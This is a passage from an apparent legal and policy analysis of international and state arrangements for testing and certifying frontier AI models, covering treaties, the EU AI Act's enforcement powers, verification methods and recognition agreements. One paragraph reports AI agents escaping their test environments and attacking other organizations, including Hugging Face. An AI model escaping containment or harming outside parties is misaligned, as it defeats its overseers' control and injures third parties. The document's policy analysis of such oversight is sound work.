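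A new federal commitment could defeat even the optional version. If the President and the British Prime Minister agreed that their national institutes would be the only channel for testing American models, a challenger would cite *Garamendi* and argue that separate arrangements with California undermined the deal. The state could answer with *Medellín v. Texas*, in which the Supreme Court described *Garamendi* as part of a narrow line of cases about settling claims against foreign governments and companies. That is a good answer, but a state should not rely on it if Congress has also approved the channel by statute, because the case would then look much more like *Crosby*.

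When choosing among foreign certifiers, California could ask whether a laboratory used sound methods, protected model weights and disclosed who paid it. If its officials refused every certificate from a country because they disapproved of its government, they would be making the kind of judgement that the Court condemned in *Zschernig*. They could still ask whether a laboratory is independent of its government, but they should decide that using evidence about that laboratory.

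A state could also reduce its risk by telling the State Department about a planned agreement. If the department did not object, its silence would not amount to consent, but it would weaken a later claim of diplomatic harm, just as the federal government's change of view on the Quebec link weakened its claim. However, an early federal objection would help the state's opponents in court.

### Memoranda with Denmark and the United Kingdom

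Most cooperation between states and foreign governments takes place under memoranda of understanding, which record intentions without creating legal duties. California has signed at least two that mention AI, but neither provides for testing or certifying a model.

California and Denmark signed the broader agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding on the Establishment of a Framework for Strategic Cooperation* (2025), on 22 August 2025. Denmark's foreign minister called it the most comprehensive agreement Denmark had made with any US state, according to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech* (2025). The preamble says that both governments want to develop AI and recognize the need for a "safe, secure, and trustworthy digital future". The operative sections refer more generally to emerging technologies, technology policy and cyber resilience. They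 provide for visits, workshops, research partnerships, discussions of regulation and digital safety, and at least one meeting a year to review an action plan.

The Danish memorandum lasts five years, and either government can end it by written notice, though each will try to give 60 days' warning. It involves no exchange of funds, and each government's staff remain under that government's orders. The memorandum also states that neither side's commitments depend on reciprocal action by the other, so it lacks one of the signs of a compact that the Supreme Court identified in *Northeast Bancorp*. Officials could use it now to compare methods for testing AI systems, and a court would be unlikely to object.

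California's memorandum with the United Kingdom, signed on 16 February 2026, is Britain's twelfth with a US state, according to The Independent's *Britain strengthens ties with California*. Its preamble mentions the responsible advancement of AI (Governor of California, 2026). But California could not fairly present the memorandum as an AI safety agreement, because the UK government's *UK–California climate and energy agreement* (2026) lists its priorities as clean energy, climate resilience, carbon management, transport and environmental protection.

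National governments have gone further, and a state could copy some of their terms. Australia and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on AI safety and security in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia and United Kingdom signed memorandum of understanding* (2026). The United Kingdom and Canada renewed their own partnership later that year. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), they plan to exchange evaluation methods, develop compatible security standards so that each can recognize good practice in the other, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. California could agree to all of these terms, but it could not copy their plan to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because the national governments control access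 to those channels.

### What a memorandum leaves to the developer

A memorandum cannot bind a company, because the company is not a party to it and the document is not law. If California and the British institute wanted to evaluate a model together, they could agree on the tasks and scoring, but each would need the developer's permission to run the tests and would have no remedy if the developer refused.

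California may also be unable to share confidential information, because SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the recipients of incident reports. A promise to share information with the British government would not change the statute, and a California official who sent the reports anyway could be breaking state law. A staff exchange would not avoid the restriction, since a British tester on loan to California would still be a foreign government's employee. The institute also owes duties of confidence to the developers that give it access.

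The simplest solution is for the developer to sign an agreement that lets both governments see the results and states the purpose and duration of their access. Many developers might accept if one joint evaluation replaced two. For reports that the law requires companies to file, the California legislature would need to add approved foreign institutes to the list of recipients and require equivalent protection for trade secrets. A state still could not authorize a transfer that federal export controls prohibited, so it should exclude any controlled technical data, including model weights, unless the developer had the necessary federal licence.

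## International bodies created by governments

National governments, unlike California, can found an international organization, pay its staff and promise one another to act on its findings. Its authority over a developer in San Francisco would still have to come from US law, so how the United States joins and the statutes that give the organization's decisions legal effect matter more than the powers in its charter.

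### Treaty, executive agreement or network

The United States joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, by ratifying a treaty in 1957. A treaty could give an AI certifier any power the member countries chose, but US courts might not enforce the certifier's decisions unless Congress also passed a law.

An executive agreement does not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did when the United States joined the World Trade Organization. The President can also make one without a new vote in Congress if an earlier treaty authorizes it or if it rests solely on the President's constitutional powers over foreign relations. However, no existing treaty clearly authorizes an AI certifier.

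Governments can also cooperate without a binding agreement. Officials from national testing institutes can form a network, publish joint methods and, if developers agree, test models together. The UN General Assembly could create a UN body by resolution, as it did with the UN Environment Programme in 1972. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so it could do this even if the US objected, but the body would have no power over American companies.

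| Foundation | Consent needed in the United States | Powers over US developers |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The President and two-thirds of the senators present | Voluntary assessment and certificates as evidence; stronger powers if the treaty has domestic force or Congress passes a statute |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | The President and majorities in both houses | Any of the five, if the statute grants them |
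| Executive agreement by the President alone | The President | Voluntary assessment; certificates that agencies may consider under existing statutes |
| Network of institutes | Officials with authority to take part | Voluntary assessment and certificates as evidence |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulation of AI, not individual companies. The paper calls this jurisdictional certification. It would not cover military or intelligence systems.

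The founding countries would first agree on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, that each country require licences for developing and deploying models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The 10^24 threshold is a hundredth of the one in the US state laws, so today it would cover many models far from the frontier. Each country would pass its own law and give a regulator the power to enforce it. The organization would then examine the law and the regulator's work, and certify the country if both met the standards.

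The certificate would matter because members' trade laws would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Members could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Harack's 2024 slides on the proposal, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describe two versions. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to impose such restrictions. In the strong version, a country must write them into its own law before it can be certified, so a government that wanted to spare a trading partner would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

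Suppose a country passes a good licensing law but gives its regulator only six employees. The organization finds that the regulator has not visited a data centre in a year and refuses to certify the country. The country's developers lose customers in all the member countries, even if they followed every rule, so they press their government to hire more inspectors. The organization can therefore get a country to strengthen its regulator without inspecting developers itself. A country that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still impose any penalties itself.

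The import ban is the least convincing part of the plan. Customs officers can identify a chip, but they can't easily tell whether engineers used a particular model to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to develop further to cover software. A narrower ban on selling access to models from uncertified countries would be much easier to enforce.

Trade restrictions would also have to comply with international trade law. Trager and colleagues think they would comply, because the main agreements allow measures that protect life, health or essential security interests. But a government cannot rely on the security exception simply by declaring that its security is at stake, because a World Trade Organization panel held in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether the exception applied.

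### An agency on the nuclear model

The IAEA sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency on this model. The agency would grow out of existing cooperation between national institutes, start monitoring countries' regulation, and later try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified.

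Belfield argues that frontier AI suits this treatment because training needs scarce, expensive and visible equipment. For many steps in making advanced chips, only one to three companies in the world do the work, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment or material has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He assumes that progress will continue to depend heavily on computing power, and acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken his case.

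Despite its nuclear model, Belfield's agency would resemble the organization that Trager and colleagues propose, since both would certify national regulation and make trade depend on the result. An agency that mainly inspected developers itself would be closer to the IAEA. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and a similar exemption for the leading AI powers would leave out the developers that most need inspection. The United States and China, where most of those developers are based, could also veto any penalty in the Security Council.

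### How aviation and financial bodies get results

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments' aviation safety systems but cannot ground an airliner. Its auditors use standard questions to check eight elements of each system, including laws, technical staff, licensing and inspections. An unsatisfactory answer lowers the country's score until the government provides evidence that it has fixed the problem.

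The penalties for failing to meet International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards come from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether countries meet them, and can restrict the airlines of those that do not. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing US services but could not add new ones until Mexico recovered its rating in 2023. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, according to Trager and colleagues.

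The audits have found large gaps. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average implementation score of 68.67 per cent for its audit activities from 2022 to 2024. The lowest score for any element was 57.14 per cent, for resolving known safety problems, and governments postponed ten audits or related visits. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite enormous growth in traffic. Aircraft and navigation improved greatly in that time, and ICAO's universal audits began only in about 1999, so the audits can explain only part of the decline.

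The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has even less formal authority. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 without a treaty. Its assessors examine a country's laws, visit the country and judge whether the laws work in practice. FATF can then put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business there. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. As Trager and colleagues acknowledge, money laundering is hard to measure, so better compliance does not prove that laundering has declined.

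A US statute gives some of these international findings legal effect in the United States. American banks must apply extra checks to accounts they hold for certain foreign banks, including those licensed in a country that an international group has designated as non-cooperative on money laundering. The designation counts only if the United States belongs to the group and its representative agreed. This statute may be the best existing model for an AI law. Congress could require similar restrictions on AI trade with a country that failed certification, if the US representative agreed with the finding. An American official would share responsibility for each decision, which would reduce the concern about delegating power to a foreign body.

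### How far a President could go without Congress

A President could most safely join an AI certifier by executive agreement if federal agencies already had the authority to carry out the agreement's terms. The Obama administration used this reasoning in 2013 to join the Minamata Convention on mercury without a Senate vote. Under a similar AI agreement, the President could send experts to the certifier, share test methods and have CAISI, the federal testing centre, assess models with their developers' permission.

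Long-term US membership in an international certifier would be harder to secure. A statute lets the Secretary of State arrange US participation in unplanned international activities, but it does not authorize membership in an international organization, or participation in one for more than a year without Congress's approval. Congress would also control the certifier's US funding. A later President could withdraw the United States, as Donald Trump twice did from the Paris climate agreement, which the country had joined without a Senate vote.

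Even if the Senate approves a treaty, American courts may not enforce decisions made under it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Senate had approved the treaties underlying the International Court of Justice's ruling on Mexican prisoners. One of them, the UN Charter, provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act, not as an instruction to domestic courts. The Charter's remedy for noncompliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts thought automatic enforcement by American courts would be inconsistent with that political remedy.

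Justice Stephen Breyer, one of three dissenters, objected that treaties seldom specify whether they operate as domestic law, because countries have different rules on this. His objection was reasonable, but the drafters of an AI treaty now know that the US Supreme Court will look closely at the wording. They could state in the text that courts must enforce the certifier's decisions, and the Senate could approve the treaty on that basis. Congress would still have to pass statutes to create criminal penalties or spend money.

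Later changes to the certifier's standards also raise a problem, which the federal appeals court in Washington considered in *NRDC v. EPA* (D.C. Cir. 2006). The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to phase out the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, but allowed exceptions for critical uses. The treaty's members later decided the amounts and conditions for those exceptions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to follow those decisions.

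The appeals court held that the members' later decisions were political commitments and not law it could enforce against the EPA. The Senate had approved the treaty, and Congress had passed a statute to carry it out, but neither had approved these decisions. The court warned that treating them as binding would raise serious constitutional questions about delegating lawmaking power to an international body.

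Suppose the Senate approves an AI treaty in 2028 that requires a particular biological weapons test, and the certifier adopts a harder one in 2029. Under the reasoning in *NRDC v. EPA*, the new test would probably not bind American developers until a US agency with the necessary power adopted it. Frontier AI standards need frequent revision, so any treaty or implementing statute should provide a quick procedure for a US agency to adopt the revisions.

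### Which US statutes could support an inspection

No federal statute clearly lets an international body inspect an AI developer, but Congress has authorized such inspections in other industries. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress passed a law providing for international inspections of private chemical plants. If the owner refuses entry, US officials must obtain a warrant. A 2006 law provides for some International Atomic Energy Agency inspections in the United States. Neither law covers AI, but both would be useful models for one that does.

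The table shows how far the more general federal statutes might apply to an international AI certifier. Its entries are inferences, since no court has considered those statutes in a case about such a body.

| Existing law | Powers of US officials | Use to an international certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes governing CAISI's parent agency | Research, standards work and tests that developers accept | Supports joint voluntary testing |
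| Defense Production Act | Demand records and inspect premises to carry out the Act, while Congress keeps these powers in force | Might let US officials gather evidence for national defence; does not admit international inspectors |
| Export Control Reform Act | Restrict exports of chips and technology, and inspect records to enforce the restrictions | Could support chip restrictions against uncertified countries, but not general safety inspections |
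| Federal Trade Commission Act | Demand reports and investigate deceptive claims, sometimes at a foreign agency's request | Might help with a false safety claim; gives no power to test every model |

The Defense Production Act comes closest to supporting compulsory access. President Joe Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required reports about large training runs, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer could argue that Congress meant the Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to enforce a foreign body's safety standard. Even if US officials obtained the developer's records, they would need separate authority to share confidential material with the certifier.

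The executive branch has more power over exports than over imports. The President could probably deny advanced chips to many uncertified countries without a new statute. The Commerce Department can block some technology from countries it lists as foreign adversaries, including China, but a ban on AI products from every uncertified country would probably need action by Congress.

The federal government could also stop a voluntary inspection. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all users for 18 days. A similar directive could bar an international certifier's foreign staff from accessing a model even if the developer had invited them.

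### What inspectors would need to verify

A body that certifies countries could do much of its work with ordinary methods, such as reading laws, interviewing regulators and checking a sample of their files. Finding out whether the regulators had missed a secret training run would be much harder.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how to locate AI chips, check that known chips are not performing a prohibited training run, and confirm that a test used the right model. It assumes that the party cheating may be a well-resourced government.

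Inspectors could begin locating chips immediately if governments let them into data centres. They would count the chips and install cameras to detect any removal. Devices that transmit a chip's location would be less intrusive, but a government might tamper with them. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for hidden data centres, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites.

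Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Governments could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but would be inefficient for a large joint training run. Scher and Thiergart thought one type of secure add-on for existing chips could be ready to install in less than two years, but they expected most of the methods they studied to need years of research.

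An inspector has to know that the model being tested is the one the company uses. Secure areas on chips could run an agreed test without revealing the model's weights to the inspector or the confidential test questions to the developer. Current chips may not withstand an attack by a major government, and even a secure test is of little use if it measures the wrong danger. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers would help with all three tasks and need no new hardware.

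National regulation is also at an early stage. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August. Most were weak on verification and compliance, and fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If a certifier set demanding standards now, many countries would probably fail to meet them.

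### Where governments stand in December 2026

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in November 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

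AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance on good practice, which was finished in July 2026. A certifier could base its test methods on that guidance, but the network itself only exchanges knowledge. The American member, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it expanded its testing agreements with developers, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards, which lets evaluators test more thoroughly for dangerous abilities. They do so by agreement, so an international body that relied on CAISI would get only the access that developers chose to give.

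The United States and China opened a separate channel in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. Before a November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover good practice in testing advanced models and a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the summit that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

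Shared testing methods would help a future certifier, and a warning line could be valuable even if no certifier is created. But Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so his administration seems unlikely to give an international body power over American developers.

Other governments are more willing. On 21 September, 22 leaders asked UN members to consider a new institution that would write standards, support verification and convene governments once AI systems pass agreed capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Australia, Canada, Germany and the European Commission backed the call, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not listed as signatories. The call creates no institution and sets no thresholds.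 The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027.

Several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, supported a declaration that France led on 9 November. The supporters plan a public collection of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or system of sanctions in the French government's announcement. Comparable risk assessments would make a certifier's work easier, but nobody has to supply them.

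In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. They wanted verification that outsiders could audit and an independent body to oversee it. Governments have not made a binding agreement on either.

### Weak enforcement, secrecy and exclusion

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that agreements like the November declaration would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow them up. Defenders of jurisdictional certification can answer that trade restrictions would provide enforcement, as they do in aviation. The strong version would also address the usual problem of each government waiting for another to impose a penalty, because members would have to act together to avoid enforcement.

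That answer works for countries that depend on larger markets, but less well for the United States and China. Many governments would hesitate to give up American models or Chinese goods over a failed audit. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strong version could collapse if a key market left. The certifier would therefore have the least influence over the United States and China, the two countries it most needs to cover, unless both wanted it.

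Governments may also fear that inspectors will pass secrets to rivals. In jurisdictional certification, national regulators examine the developers and tell the international body only what it needs to know. Trager and colleagues write that the IAEA learned to handle intelligence from its members by limiting which staff could see it and punishing leaks. These safeguards would protect companies reasonably well, but they would also make the certifier depend on the honesty of national regulators. As a compromise, a small international team could check selected findings on the developer's own computers, supervised by the country's regulator.

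Poorer countries object that a certifier founded by the leading AI powers could restrict their trade under standards they had no part in writing. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an opinion piece, defends the slower UN process because every country has a seat. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for less advanced countries but give the most advanced ones more influence, because they might otherwise refuse to join.

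A smaller group could agree sooner and share sensitive information more easily. But it might leave out China, as the network of institutes does, and Chinese developers would then have little reason to accept its tests. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry-funded US body that would test frontier models from every country, which raises the same problem. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* observes that he does not explain how the body would compel Chinese companies to submit their models. The United States could bar untested models from its own market, but they could still be used elsewhere.

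Governments should probably start with a small group of countries whose regulators can already do the work, and publish clear conditions for joining. The group should delay trade restrictions against poorer countries until it has offered them technical help and a fair chance to qualify.

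## Joint regulators and recognised certificates in the EU, Canada and Germany

The European Commission can order an AI developer, on behalf of all 27 EU member states, to open its model to inspection. No group of US states has that power, and neither does the international network of testing institutes. The Commission's power comes from EU law. Canadian provinces and German states (Länder) have instead tried to set up joint regulators by agreement, the provinces for securities and the Länder for gambling. Only the EU's arrangement covers AI, so any lesson for an AI certifier from the Canadian and German efforts is an inference.

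### One supervisor for 27 countries

National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Commission alone supervises developers of "general-purpose AI models", the Act's term for a broad class that includes frontier models. It does so through one of its departments, the AI Office.

The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. They must also evaluate the model,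 reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A developer can release a model without a certificate or the Commission's permission. Of the five powers a certifier might hold, the Commission has compulsory access and something close to a stop order, but it cannot make certification a condition of sale.

The member states consented to this arrangement in two stages. Each ratified the EU treaties, and the Council, where national ministers vote, then adopted the Act jointly with the European Parliament. The Council can pass such a law with the votes of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. A member state that votes against the law is still bound by it unless it leaves the EU, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

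### What the Commission can demand

If the AI Office suspected that a model could help intruders shut down a power grid, it would normally first discuss the developer's tests and safeguards, then ask for documents. If the documents did not settle the matter, the office could evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the office investigate systemic risks directly, especially after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A majority of the panel can issue an alert, and the office must then decide within two weeks whether to act.

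The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the source code, the model weights and the same level of access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did, so that the developer cannot learn the test and prepare for it. An American state that demanded this much access might face a claim that it had taken the developer's property.

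The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Many qualified evaluators have worked for developers, so this test could exclude some of the best candidates. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

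After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must disclose its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can usually inspect the full file if they promise not to show it to their client.

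In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. A developer might challenge that power because it appears in a regulation the Commission wrote to implement the Act, and an implementing regulation may not add essential elements to the law it implements.

### Enforcement in late 2026

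The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, but still calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

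A harder case arose when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not models in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. That reading makes sense as policy, because the harm does not depend on whether the model was for sale, but its legal basis is less secure. The Act ties a developer's duties to placing a model on the market, and breaking into a company's computers does not obviously count as that.

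Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, so it had apparently not yet used its strongest powers against either.

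The AI Office may also have too few people to use those powers often. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since warned EU leaders in writing that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. A commission of three US states would have much less money to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

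### How much power the EU can delegate

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so having it supervise developers raised no serious question about delegation. A separate EU agency for certifying frontier models would raise one, because the Court of Justice's 1958 Meroni judgment limits the discretionary powers that EU institutions can delegate to separate bodies.

The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, ran a scheme that used levies to even out the price of scrap for steelmakers. It let two private bodies calculate and collect the levies. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the demands for payment it received. In *Meroni v High Authority*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to its supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making policy. The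 delegation was also defective because the private bodies did not have to give reasons or meet the other conditions that bound the High Authority.

For decades, lawyers treated the *Meroni* rule as a strict limit on EU agencies. The Court relaxed it in 2014, in a case about short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). An EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA the kind of policy choice that *Meroni* forbade.

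The Court disagreed. ESMA could act only if a threat to the financial system had cross-border effects and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, its measures were temporary and courts could review them. The Court also emphasized that the EU legislature had created ESMA as a public body, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*. ESMA still had to make difficult judgements about markets, but the regulation set out what it had to consider.

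An AI agency could probably satisfy the same test if EU law specified the dangers it should assess, the evidence it needed and the grounds for refusing a certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already makes comparable decisions when it certifies aircraft designs. A law that required the agency to admit only "acceptable" models would be much easier to challenge in court. The present arrangement is legally safer than either, because outside experts test the model and the Commission decides what to do about the results.

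### Why frontier models have no notified body

The EU lets private certifiers make binding decisions about many products. A national authority checks a certifier's competence and independence and then notifies the Commission, which is why EU law calls these certifiers notified bodies. A certificate from a notified body in Portugal is valid in Finland without separate approval from the Finnish government.

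The AI Act uses notified bodies to assess some "high-risk" systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI inside medical devices that already need an outside check. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess their own systems. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

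This method comes from EU product law, in which a certifier, called a notified body, checks whether a product is safe for its intended purpose. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its developer may not learn what the model can do until after training it. The EU therefore put general-purpose models under continuing supervision. If a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic device on a frontier model, a notified body may examine the device and ask for information about the model, but its certificate covers only the device.

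The nearest equivalent to a compulsory outside audit is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself does not require outside evaluation of frontier models, but according to CSIS the code does, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find suitable experts. The second exception is understandable while the profession is young, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to search hard for experts.

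### Taking an American test report to Europe

Under a mutual recognition agreement, governments accept test results or certificates issued by bodies in each other's territory, without having to adopt the same safety rules. The United States and the European Community signed one in 1998 that covered products including telecommunications equipment, electrical goods and medicines. An American certifier approved under the agreement assesses a radio against European rules, and European authorities accept its decision. The United States joined by executive agreement, and the agencies involved relied largely on powers Congress had already given them.

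Under the agreement, regulators trusted each other more in some fields than in others. The section on radio equipment worked, but the EU suspended the section on electrical safety because the US workplace safety agency insisted on assessing European laboratories itself. American and European drug regulators took almost 20 years to start relying widely on each other's factory inspections, and did so only after examining each other's inspectorates in detail.

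Accreditation networks do some of this checking without a treaty. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) links the national bodies that accredit laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) links those that accredit certifiers. Members send experts to examine one another's work and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The two networks agreed to merge into Global Accreditation Cooperation. Their arrangements help a regulator in Spain trust a laboratory in Colorado, but cannot require the regulator to accept the laboratory's report.

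Brexit shows how much recognition agreements matter. When the transition period ended in 2020, British certifiers lost their power to issue EU certificates because the UK and the EU had not agreed to recognize each other's certifiers. The British certifiers were as competent as before, with the same staff and equipment.

The AI Act takes the same approach. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, certifiers from outside the EU may act as notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reproduces, links this rule to the EU's World Trade Organization commitments on accepting foreign test results. The 1998 agreement has no section on AI, so an American firm cannot use it to certify even a high-risk AI system for the European market.

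The table shows what happens at each stage to a report from a laboratory in Colorado. The entries on AI are inferences from the Act and the existing agreement.

| Stage | Radio transmitter | High-risk AI system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that the laboratory is competent | Accreditation recognized through ILAC | Possible through ILAC once accreditors agree on criteria | Possible in principle, but agreed tests are scarce |
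| Finding a European rule to test against | EU radio equipment law | The Act's high-risk requirements | The developer's duties on evaluation and risk |
| Authorizing an American certifier | The 1998 agreement | A new agreement under Article 39 | Article 39 does not apply |
| Obtaining a certificate valid across the EU | Yes | Yes, for systems that need a notified body | No such certificate exists |

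Before a new mutual recognition agreement could cover frontier models, the EU would therefore have to create a certificate for general-purpose models or provide that an approved outside evaluation satisfies one of the developer's duties. Either change would need legislation by the Parliament and the Council. An agreement with the United States could then let American testing laboratories carry out the certification or evaluation.

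In the meantime, the Colorado report could still serve as evidence. The developer could include it in its risk assessment, and the AI Office might decide that the report answered some of the office's questions. The office would need to know which version of the model the laboratory tested, how much access it had and who paid. Governments are not yet well prepared to exchange such information. The World Internet Conference report on 24 countries found particularly clear gaps in sharing risk information across borders.

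### Canada's securities regulator

Canada regulates securities province by province, so a company raising money across the country may have to deal with 13 provincial and territorial regulators. Reformers have wanted a single regulator for decades, and the federal government tried to create one by statute. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada advised unanimously that Parliament lacked the power to pass the statute, because it would have taken over the daily regulation of a provincial subject. But the Court said that Parliament could deal with dangers to the financial system as a whole, and it encouraged the federal and provincial governments to cooperate.

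Ontario and British Columbia then agreed with the federal government to create a cooperative regulator, and Saskatchewan, New Brunswick, Prince Edward Island and Yukon joined them. Each province would pass the same securities law and delegate its administration to a joint authority. Parliament would pass a separate law on risks to the whole financial system, which the same authority would also administer. A council of ministers from the participating governments would supervise the authority and vote on changes to the uniform provincial law.

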